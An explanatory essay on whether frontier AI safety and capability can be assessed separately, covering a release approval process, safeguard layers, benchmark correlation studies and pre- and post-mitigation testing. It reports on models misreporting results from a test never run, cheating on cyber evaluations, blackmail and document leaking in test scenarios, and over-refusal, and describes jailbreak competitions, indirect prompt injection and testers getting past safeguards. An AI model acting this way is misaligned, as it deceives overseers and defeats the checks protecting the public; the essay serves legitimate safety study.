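# Whether safety and capability can be judged separately when frontier AI models are tested and approved for release

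## What is being judged when a frontier model is approved

On 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released one large language model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend important software, through a scheme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report published with the launch, both have the same weights, the numbers learned in training that turn a prompt into an answer. Fable 5 had extra safeguards that blocked risky work in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic said in the launch announcement that it had lifted these safeguards "in some areas" for Mythos 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again presented a single model under two names.

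Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Developers approve them for release based on two kinds of findings. The first is about what the model can do, particularly whether it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. The second is about whether the safeguards would keep people from using it that way. Several developers have published frameworks for weighing these findings, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on those frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI's outside analysis of Anthropic's version. It is less clear than the frameworks suggest that the two findings can be judged separately, partly because "the model" can mean several different things.

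### What stands between a request and an answer

A programmer who maintains a dental practice's booking system might give the model the source code and ask for a list of security flaws. Anthropic wants its customers to be able to do this. But a thief who had obtained the same code could send an identical request, and the list would help him break into the system. Such abilities are called dual use.

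Several layers affect how the model responds to the request. The lowest is the weights, which hold what the model has learned about programming languages and the usual mistakes in them. After the main training, the developer trains the model further to refuse dangerous requests. This also changes the weights, so Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both have this refusal training. Anthropic tested both on harmful requests in seven languages, covering 16 areas of its policy. Mythos 5 gave a harmless response to 97.09% of them and Fable 5 to 96.94%, a difference within the margin of error. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 elsewhere in the same document as the model "without safeguards" is therefore shorthand, since Mythos 5 still has its refusal training. To test the model without its training against harm as well, testers need another version, which Anthropic calls "helpful-only" and used for part of its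 biology testing.

The other layers are outside the model's weights. Safety classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 or its answer in Anthropic's own apps, the app sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and notifies the user. The dental programmer may therefore still get a list of flaws, but from Opus 4.8. A company that connects its own software to Fable 5 gets a refusal by default and has to set up any fallback itself.

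Access rules then determine who may use which configuration. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers for security professionals who have proved their identity. The programmer needs none of them, because everyday code review is open to every customer. A firm that wants to develop working attacks for authorised tests needs the middle tier, for which only organisations can apply. The top tier covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews applications for it with the US government.

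Monitoring is the last layer. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows its Safeguards Team to warn a customer or to slow down, limit, suspend or close the account.

Anthropic can also set the outer layers separately for each subject. At launch it planned a programme for life scientists that would offer Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards off but the cybersecurity safeguards on. "One model under two names" is therefore a simplification, because each combination of settings can be a different product.

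### Capability, propensity, safeguards and residual risk

Capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get the best out of it. For the dental practice, that means whether the model can find the flaws at all, given good instructions, suitable tools and enough time. One of Anthropic's internal tests resembles this task fairly closely. The model gets a fully patched open-source program and a place to start, with no hint about where a flaw might be, and has to find one and build on it. Across about 830 starting points in 228 projects, Mythos 5 produced at least a memory-safety crash, a sign of a real flaw, on 80.0% of targets, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8.

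Such a score is better read as a minimum than as a maximum, because a model can have an ability without showing it in a test. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) calls having the ability competence and showing it performance. Testers call the effort to close that gap elicitation, and it can be very simple. On a test of attacks against the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, Anthropic told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early, and the average score rose from 10.44 to 10.75.

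Propensity is what a model tends to do in ordinary use, as opposed to what it is able to do. A model asked to check a booking system might read every file, give up after three, or make things up. Among the shortcomings of Mythos 5, Anthropic lists a case in which the model concluded from a test it never ran that it had found a security issue. A model that can find real flaws can still do this, and a high capability score does not show whether it will.

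Researchers have had better tools for scoring capability than for scoring propensity. A standard approach is item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew up around human testing. In its simplest form the probability of success on a task is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of whoever takes the test and $b$ is the difficulty of the task. More ability always helps. Propensities are different, since a model can have too much of one as well as too little. With too little caution it might try out an attack on the live booking system; with too much it might decline to read the code. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the S-shaped curve above to propensities, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) supplies test items for the extended model. Each item has a lower and an upper bound, $[b_l, b_u]$, and $\theta$ now stands for how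 strong the tendency is. The work is new. Anthropic's evidence on propensity for Mythos 5 came from elsewhere, chiefly simulated conversations and the monitoring of its own staff's use.

Fable 5's safeguards route some requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic treats Fable's overall propensity as a mixture of the two models' behaviour. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but the product customers use does not behave in quite the same way.

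A safeguard is anything that keeps a capability from being misused, including every layer above the bare weights. Its effect on the task depends on where the developer sets it. For Fable 5, Anthropic classified searches for flaws by how much the model adds. Finding flaws that other tools can already find counted as low-risk, while finding flaws that no other widely available model can find counted as high-risk. The classifiers aimed to stop the high-risk searches, but they also stopped a large fraction of the low-risk ones. Anthropic calls these probably harmless requests the safety margin and blocks them on purpose to miss fewer dangerous ones. The dental programmer's request could easily have fallen within this margin.

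A few months later, the programmer would not have been refused. Anthropic began to permit searches for flaws in source code with Claude Opus 5 in July. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, extends that permission to every user of the model, which is better at cyber tasks than Fable 5. Anthropic therefore loosened the restriction on this task while its models' cyber capability grew. From the refusal in June, the programmer could learn what Anthropic allowed, but very little about what the model could do.

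Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, defines residual risk as "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations". In the dental case it is roughly the chance that the thief gets a list of flaws despite the safeguards, combined with the damage the list would do. Some routes to that harm bypass the classifiers. Someone who stole the weights, for example, would get the refusal training with them, but would have no reason to run the classifiers and would not be subject to Anthropic's access rules or monitoring. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected biological capabilities of Mythos 5, for example by theft. It still rated the catastrophic risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as low, though higher than for any earlier model and "with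 significant uncertainty". Such a rating is a judgement that people make from many tests and some guesses about who the attackers are, rather than the result of any test.

### From the first tests to release and after

Anthropic's route to release serves as the example here. Other developers have their own, with different thresholds and job titles.

The approval process begins with capability tests. Anthropic's staff run most of them, on several versions of the model from different points in training, and outsiders run the rest. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had Mythos 5 attack simulated computer networks and reported that it got through one of them from start to finish in six of ten attempts. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, looked at whether the model could automate AI research. Anthropic switched the safeguards off for the cyber tests to find out what the underlying model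 could do and what the Glasswing partners would have access to.

Anthropic then chooses the safeguards. In principle, it bases them on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger protection. In practice, the thresholds don't fully determine the choice. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two tiers of cyber risk but still added new blocks. It found it hard to say whether the model had crossed the threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, so it treated the model as if it had. Its procedure also allows a less detailed analysis of whether a model has crossed a threshold when the safeguards for that threshold are already in place, because the answer then matters less.

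Next, people try to break the safeguards. For Fable 5, these were Anthropic's own staff, several specialist firms, the UK institute, and members of the public competing for rewards through a company called Gray Swan. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would suggest the safeguards had worked, not that the model lacked the skill. The public competition drew about 100,000 attempts. Two got a single task past the safeguards, and none produced a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. These results are only indirect evidence about Fable 5, because the contestants were attacking Opus 4.8 behind a similar set of safeguards. The UK institute tested Fable 5's actual safeguards, and within a few hours its testers were getting answers to single questions about attacking computers. After about two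 more days, they could sometimes get several steps of an attack out of the model, though not reliably a complete one. They were still working on it when Anthropic released Fable 5.

At Anthropic, specialists write up the findings, colleagues criticise them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the framework, determines how the new model changes the company's overall assessment of risk. The company publishes that assessment every three to six months as a Risk Report. Under the policy in force since July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and any release plans that depend on it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the same risk, the board and the Trust must approve it too.

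Governments do not sign off on releases under that procedure, but they have a role in the process. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026), Anthropic promised US agencies early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.

Testing continues after release. The Safeguards Team monitors traffic, outside researchers can report jailbreaks, and Anthropic retrains its classifiers in response. The Fable 5 on sale in July had a different classifier from the one testers attacked in June. An approval is therefore a judgement of a configuration at a certain date, and parts of it can change within weeks.

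### Three senses of "separable"

Safety and capability are separable *in measurement* if testers can score each independently of the other, *in engineering* if developers can build or change one without affecting the other, and *in decision* if whoever approves a model can rule on one without weighing the other.

Suppose testers plant 100 flaws in programs like the dental booking system. The model finds 80 of them with its safeguards off and reports 2 with them on. The first figure measures the model's ability and the second measures what gets past the safeguards, so the two seem clearly separate in measurement.

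Having two separate scores does not make it easier for engineers to keep the thief's at 2 and the programmer's at 80, because both people send the same words and the same code. Anthropic similarly says of professional hacking work that an authorised test and a real attack can look alike, and that telling them apart requires knowing who is asking and whether they have permission. A classifier that sees only the text lacks this information, so it blocks the programmer whenever it blocks the thief. Access rules can help if the programmer is able to prove who she is, but they also shut out honest people who can't.

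The count of 2 flaws that slipped through also does not settle whether to approve the model. The flaws hardly matter if any free scanner would have found them, but they may matter a great deal if no other tool can find them and hospitals and banks also run the affected software. The official who has to approve the model cannot tell which is true from the count alone, so she has to know what the model is capable of finding.

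A law could require separate approvals for capability and safeguards even if nobody knew how to measure them separately. A developer can also know how to change safeguards without changing the underlying model, while the approval decision still covers both. Anthropic made two products from a single set of weights by varying the safeguards. Yet when the US government received a report in June 2026 of a way past Fable 5's safeguards, it put export controls on both products, including the one from which Anthropic had deliberately removed the cyber safeguards.

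## Whether safety scores rise and fall with capability scores

Researchers can check whether safety and capability can be measured separately by scoring many models on both and comparing the rankings. If the models that do best at mathematics also do best on a safety test, the test may actually be measuring general ability. A developer could then train a bigger model, see its safety score rise and announce progress on safety without having done any work on it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this practice safetywashing, and in *Safetywashing* they tested how many common benchmarks would allow it. Newer models have long overtaken the ones they tested, so their figures are out of date, but their method is still in use.

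### How the 2024 study worked

Ren and colleagues started from a table with a row for each of 26 chat models and a column for each of twelve capability benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that yields a score, and these covered subjects such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. A separate table held 27 base models, which have had the main training but not the later training that turns a model into an assistant. They then standardised each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not count for more than the others.

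The next step turns twelve columns into one number per model. Principal component analysis finds the set of weights, one per benchmark, that spreads the models out as far as possible when each model's standardised scores are multiplied by the weights and added up. Those weights are the first principal component, $PC_1$. If $B$ is the standardised table, the score of model $i$ is

$$\text{Capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

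This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models and 78.3% among the base models. A model that did well on one of the twelve tests usually did well on most of the others, which is the main reason to trust a single capability score.

Finally, Ren and colleagues ran the same models on safety benchmarks, flipped the scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer, and computed each benchmark's Spearman correlation with the capability score. This correlation compares rankings, so it is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. They also correlated the safety scores with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model, which they could estimate for 21 of the chat models.

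A small case shows the arithmetic. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented model | Maths | Knowledge | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Jailbreaks resisted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | −1.0 | 45 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 40 | −1.5 | 35 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 50 | −0.5 | 60 | 85 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 1.0 | 55 | 35 |
| E | 60 | 80 | 2.0 | 75 | 50 |

The maths scores average 40 with a standard deviation of 14.1, so model A is 1.41 standard deviations below the mean in maths. In knowledge it is exactly average. With only two positively correlated tests, the first principal component always weights them equally, at about 0.71 each, so A's capability score is 0.71 × (−1.41 + 0) = −1.0. The component captures 85% of the variation in this table. For five models the Spearman correlation is $1 - \sum d^2/20$, where $d$ is the difference between a model's capability rank and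 its safety rank. On the truthfulness quiz only C and D swap places, so the correlation is 0.9. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, the squared differences add up to 22 and the correlation is −0.1. Ren and colleagues would suspect that the quiz measures capability, but not that the jailbreak test does.

### Which safety tests tracked capability

For comparison, scores on the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. The capability benchmarks in the study correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation under 0.40 as low. By these standards, around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. The table shows some of their results for chat models.

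| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
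| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists jailbreak prompts written by people | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

The tests near the top mostly measure what a model knows or understands. Sycophancy is a propensity, and it got worse as the models got more capable. Ren and colleagues noted this contrast but warned against relying on it without measuring, since people had drawn wrong conclusions about other benchmarks from plausible verbal arguments.

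Ren and colleagues asked whether a developer could raise a safety score just by building a more capable model. Scores on the weapons benchmark have a correlation of −0.88 with capability, so they tend to fall as models become more capable, and the researchers judged the benchmark safe from safetywashing. But a correlation of −0.88 is about as bad as 0.88 for measuring safety separately from capability. The benchmark tests knowledge and gives higher scores to models that know less, and anyone who knows how capable a model is can predict its score fairly well.

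Sometimes the tie to capability comes from the scoring formula. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, and it splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(p-c)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[p(1-p)\right]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

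Here $c$ is the confidence and $p$ is how often the model is right when it has that confidence. A model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.09 and 0.24. The difference comes from the second term, which rewards accuracy. Across the chat models, a safety score based on the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while one based on the square root of the first term alone correlated at 0.20. So it was possible to separate calibration from capability, but the Brier score, the popular metric, did not do so.

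### What can be inferred from a correlation

Ren and colleagues cautioned that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. Random scores would correlate with nothing. Some tests also separate models too poorly to be useful. On MoralChoice, another ethics benchmark in the study, most models scored close to 100%. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a different fault in R-Judge, in which a model judges whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. A model that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690 on the benchmark's headline metric, higher than five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe to some degree.

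A high correlation doesn't show that two properties are the same, either. Suppose the maker of the invented model E retrained it to repeat popular myths, and its truthfulness score fell from 75 to 30 while its maths and knowledge scores didn't change. The correlation between truthfulness and capability across the five models would drop from 0.9 to −0.1. The original 0.9 reflected how five developers had built their models, and they could build the next one differently. A shared cause can also produce a correlation, as when a rich developer spends heavily on both training compute and safety work. To see whether the two scores move together in a single model, testers have to change that model and test it again, for instance with its safeguards on and then off.

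Correlations between safety and capability scores depend heavily on which models are included. Leaving model A out of the invented table changes the correlation between jailbreak resistance and capability from −0.1 to −0.6. The real study had more models, but eight of its 26 chat models came from one family, Qwen 1.5, ranging from half a billion to 110 billion parameters. A pattern over that range may not hold among frontier models, which are all near the top of it. Every model in the main analysis was also open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it, so the results don't cover commercial products behind safety classifiers. The compute figures add less support than they seem to, because ranking the base models by compute gives almost the same order as ranking them by capability, with a correlation of 0.97.

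The correlations also sometimes differed between base and chat models. On CrowS-Pairs, a test for stereotypes, the correlation with capability was −0.32 for base models and 0.29 for chat models. For resistance to human-written jailbreaks, it was −0.79 for base models and only −0.31 for chat models. A likely reason is that weak base models often "resist" because they can't write a usable answer to a harmful request, while chat training taught the stronger models to refuse such requests.

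The same problem affects newer tests. AgentHarm measures whether an AI agent carries out harmful tasks that take several steps. Wang and colleagues note that its main score counts a failed attempt as safe. In their table of 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score and the second-lowest score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### Newer models and other tests

The broadest recent check is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which covers 53 open and closed models on 56 benchmarks. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure, then checked whether model rankings correlated more strongly within a concept than across concepts. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with rankings on capability tests than with those on other tests of the same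 concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The findings held when the researchers analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, so it is hard to attribute the 2024 result to older models alone.

Desai and colleagues also tried to predict individual answers with the simplest item response model, which gives each AI model a single ability figure. They then gave each AI model a separate figure for each benchmark and measured how much the predictions improved. When an ethics test was paired with a capability test, the gain averaged 0.012 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain was the same when both tests measured capability. By this measure, the ethics tests were about as close to capability tests as capability tests were to each other.

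Their best-explained case is BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. A typical question describes a man and a woman who both go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model may pick the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accordingly, BBQ accuracy correlated more with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024 for the BBQ questions that do have an answer in the text. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in commercial releases, and developers seldom report results on responsible-AI benchmarks at all, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

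Tests of refusal and of over-refusal, which is turning down harmless requests, were the exception because they measured something that capability tests did not. Model rankings on OR-Bench, an over-refusal test, agreed far more with rankings on other over-refusal tests than with rankings on reasoning, knowledge or comprehension tests. But models that refused more harmful requests also had a strong tendency to refuse more harmless ones, so a refusal score on its own would reward a model that refuses everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index in December that averages refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving refusals more weight. The average corrects the incentive, but it doesn't show which of the two a model is bad at.

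"Safety" may cover too many different things for any single correlation with capability to mean much. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and needed three factors to explain most of the differences: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the code and data of Ren and colleagues and found that benchmarks weakly correlated with capability were mostly weakly correlated with each other too, and only its three jailbreak tests clearly agreed. Desai and colleagues report that the way a benchmark is scored predicted agreement better than its subject did. For example, two tests that use a language model as judge tend to rank models similarly, whatever their subjects.

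Scores on propensity tests have generally not tracked capability when researchers designed the tests to separate the two. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) establishes what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. Models trained with more compute had more accurate beliefs but were not reliably more honest about them. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's general capability and its tendency to avoid dangerous actions. Its capability scores came from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had classed an earlier version of the same leaderboard as an alignment benchmark, which suggests that researchers use these labels loosely.

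Wang and colleagues found that such correlations can change considerably as more models are tested. Early in their work, with seven models, the correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm scores was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models it was 0.02. A quarter of random draws of seven models from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. They also compared capability with behaviour in fictional scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or leak documents. More capable models tended to behave worse among the first 21 (a correlation of −0.44), but the link was much weaker among 40 (−0.16). The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34 as the panel grew from 21 models to 41. Neither change in the capability correlations was large enough to rule out chance.

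The more robust pattern in their data was that safety differed by developer among models with similar capability scores. After adjusting for capability, the developer accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation in rank on the blackmail and leaking scenarios, and for more than half on jailbreaks. These shares are rough estimates because the data included only a few models from each developer.

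### Whether stronger models are harder to jailbreak

For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute plotted models' scores on GPQA against their resistance to attacks from a public competition. More capable models did slightly better, but capability explained only about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper on that competition, also found little consistent link when it compared individual models. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, recalled that people who work on jailbreaks once expected smarter models to resist them, and said the evidence had not supported this.

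A later competition tested whether attackers could hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in the material the agents read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.31 between capability and the attackers' success, which with so few models could easily be chance. Among three Claude models, attacks succeeded less often against the larger ones, falling from 1.3% against Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. One developer's models probably share much of their safety training, so capability may matter more when that training is roughly constant, though three models are weak evidence for this.

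*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) provides stronger evidence for the old expectation. It had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings. Against a fixed attacker, more capable targets were harder to jailbreak. More capable attackers also succeeded more often, so success depended on the gap in capability between attacker and target. This may partly reconcile the findings, since a new model can resist last year's attacks better and still be no harder to jailbreak this year, when attackers have new models too.

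Over time, the best-protected models have become much harder to jailbreak. The AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known attack, while the second took over seven hours and a new technique. The institute had by then managed to jailbreak every system it had tested. Davies attributed the improvement to developers' effort and investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training. In one model he described, a jailbreak took about five hours for biological misuse, where developers have concentrated their defences, and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. If greater intelligence were the cause, one would expect the model to resist all kinds of harmful request about equally well.

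Newer results fit that account. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reported what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak for each of four frontier models, using the same automated toolkit. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that one would cost more than $14,000. The four models were on the market at the same time, and their capabilities differ by far less than a factor of a hundred. For two of the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% and 5.7%, respectively.

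Later versions of a model do not always resist jailbreaks better than earlier ones. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra resists them significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits new training techniques aimed at robustness. But *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found no steady improvement across three successive Claude models. Testers still have to attack a new model to learn how well it resists jailbreaks, even if they know how capable it is or how well its predecessor resisted them.

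A model's capability affects what an attacker gets from a successful jailbreak. Jailbreak prompts are often long and convoluted, and they can make a model worse at the task. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured this loss at Anthropic with 28 jailbreaks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, while the much stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost 7.7%. Two models with the same jailbreak rate can pose quite different risks, because the stronger one starts with more ability and keeps more of it.

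## Testing one model with its safeguards on and off

Rankings of many models don't show how much of one model's safety comes from a lack of ability and how much from its safeguards. Testing that model with its safeguards off and then on can separate the two, but either result can mislead on its own, because a model that carries out a request in a laboratory may still refuse nearly every customer who makes it, and a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

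The same model can get very different results with its safeguards on and off. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the September 2026 successors to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, again share one set of weights. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model gets a collection of crashes from an old version of Firefox and has to develop one into a working attack. Mythos 5.1, with its cyber safeguards off, succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic published no score for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's classifiers triggered consistently on every cyber capability test and passed the work to the older Opus 4.8, so its performance was nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

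*Claude Fable 5*, a guide to the June launch by the training company Data Science Dojo, gives Opus 4.8 a success rate of 8.8% at such attacks and Fable 5 a rate of 88.4%. But the 88.4% is Mythos 5's score with its safeguards off. A Fable 5 customer who set the same task would normally have got help from Opus 4.8 at best.

### The case for reporting both results

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls a test without safeguards a pre-mitigation evaluation and a test with them a post-mitigation evaluation. The model without safeguards does not always come first, because developers may train a model to refuse at the same time as they train it to be useful. If no finished model without refusals exists, the developer has to make a helpful-only version for the test.

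Testers turn safeguards off because attackers can get around them. Some attackers find jailbreaks. Others train the refusals away using fine-tuning services, which some developers sell to let customers train a model further. A thief who stole the weights could also remove the refusals through training. The pre-mitigation result estimates how much harm these people could do, and the post-mitigation result estimates how much someone could do through the ordinary product. Both are lower bounds because testers can miss abilities and jailbreaks, so a result showing danger is stronger evidence than one showing safety.

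Bowen and colleagues combine the two results into four cases.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows for release |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to sell, and to publish the weights |
| No dangerous capability | Often complies | Possibly safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before its next, stronger model |
| Dangerous capability | Refuses reliably | Possibly safe to sell with restrictions; the developer should keep the weights private and guard them against theft |
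| Dangerous capability | Often complies | Not safe to release in any form until the safeguards improve |

If a weak model answers dangerous questions without refusing but answers them badly, a developer who tested only its refusals might hold it back for no good reason. A developer who tested only its ability would release it, and might not notice the poor safeguards until a stronger model needed better ones. If a strong model refuses reliably, testing only its refusals would not show how much a thief could do with its weights.

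To show how this would work, the researchers tested four models, now long out of date. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice questions from the chemistry part of WMDP, the benchmark of weapons-related knowledge. The questions are mild enough that the models almost never refused, so the safeguards barely affected the scores. GPT-4o then rewrote the questions as open-ended requests, closer to what someone planning an attack might ask. A safety classifier flagged 39 of these as unsafe, and an automated grader scored each model's responses.

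| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

o1 and GPT-4o knew about the same amount of chemistry, but GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests at least three times as often. A capability test alone would have missed the difference.

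Which of the four cases a model belongs to depends on where the lines are set. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, the researchers' own summary, sets them at 60% accuracy and 20% compliance and calls both arbitrary. By those lines, GPT-4o needed better safeguards before any release, o1 could go on sale if OpenAI protected its weights, and the other two might have been safe even with published weights. If the accuracy line were 80%, none of the four models would count as dangerous. The sample is also very small. A compliance rate of 13% means five requests out of 39, so sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 6% to 27%, a range that includes the 20% line.

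Some people object that a developer needs only one good argument for release, either that the model can't do anything dangerous or that it reliably refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that developers also have to plan for a stronger successor in the first case and for broken safeguards in the second. In cybersecurity, the objection has lost most of its practical force since 2025, because a developer can hardly argue that a model lacks the ability when 98% of its attempts produce working attacks.

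When the researchers reviewed leading developers' reports, they singled out OpenAI's report on o1 for comparing both versions in detail. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the protected model. Anthropic's reports on Claude 3 and 3.5 covered only a "low-refusal" version and left out how often it still refused. Meta described some of its tests as "without guardrails", though the models kept refusing. Outside evaluators mostly tested the protected versions, possibly because they had no access to others. Reporting has since improved, at least at Anthropic, whose 2026 system cards list the configuration used in each test.

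### Bringing out a model's full ability

Turning off safeguards is only part of elicitation, and testers first have to decide which ones to turn off. As with Mythos 5, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1's cyber skills with only the classifiers off, and used a helpful-only version for its automated tests on known chemical and biological weapons. A model with refusal training tends to refuse those questions, which would make it look less knowledgeable than it is. But removing the refusals could in principle damage the ability that testers want to measure. Bowen and colleagues checked this by retraining open-weight Llama 3 models to be helpful-only. The models refused far less and stayed as accurate on multiple-choice chemistry questions, though such questions would not reveal damage to more practical skills.

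A helpful-only model can also produce an alarming score that is hard to interpret. In a test of how well models run online influence campaigns, the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of risk for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the people being influenced were simulated and the test had become so easy that it no longer separated strong models from one another.

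The instruction to keep trying raised Mythos 5's average score on the Chrome test by 0.31 points, but it raised Mythos 5.1's by 0.81, from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16. Testers therefore can't measure a prompt's benefit on one model and apply the same correction to later models.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also found in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computation an agent may use changes its measured capability and how fast frontier AI appears to improve. Developers also can't assume that a model lacks an ability because they never trained it to have one. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees skill at cyberattacks increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

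Scores can also be too high. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut gets credit for a skill it has not shown, so its score depends partly on its propensity to cheat. To guard against this, the Chrome test replays each attack with the computer's memory arranged differently, so a model can't pass by writing in an address it happened to see. Another test, ExploitGym, has a language model check whether each attack used the intended flaw. In Anthropic's runs, that checker was the same model as the one being tested.

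### What the UK institute's hardest test established

On 1 December 2026, AISI published its results for two OpenAI models on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising attacks. The range, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, working with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's earlier ranges contained a planted weak path for the models to find, but Zero Energy did not, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

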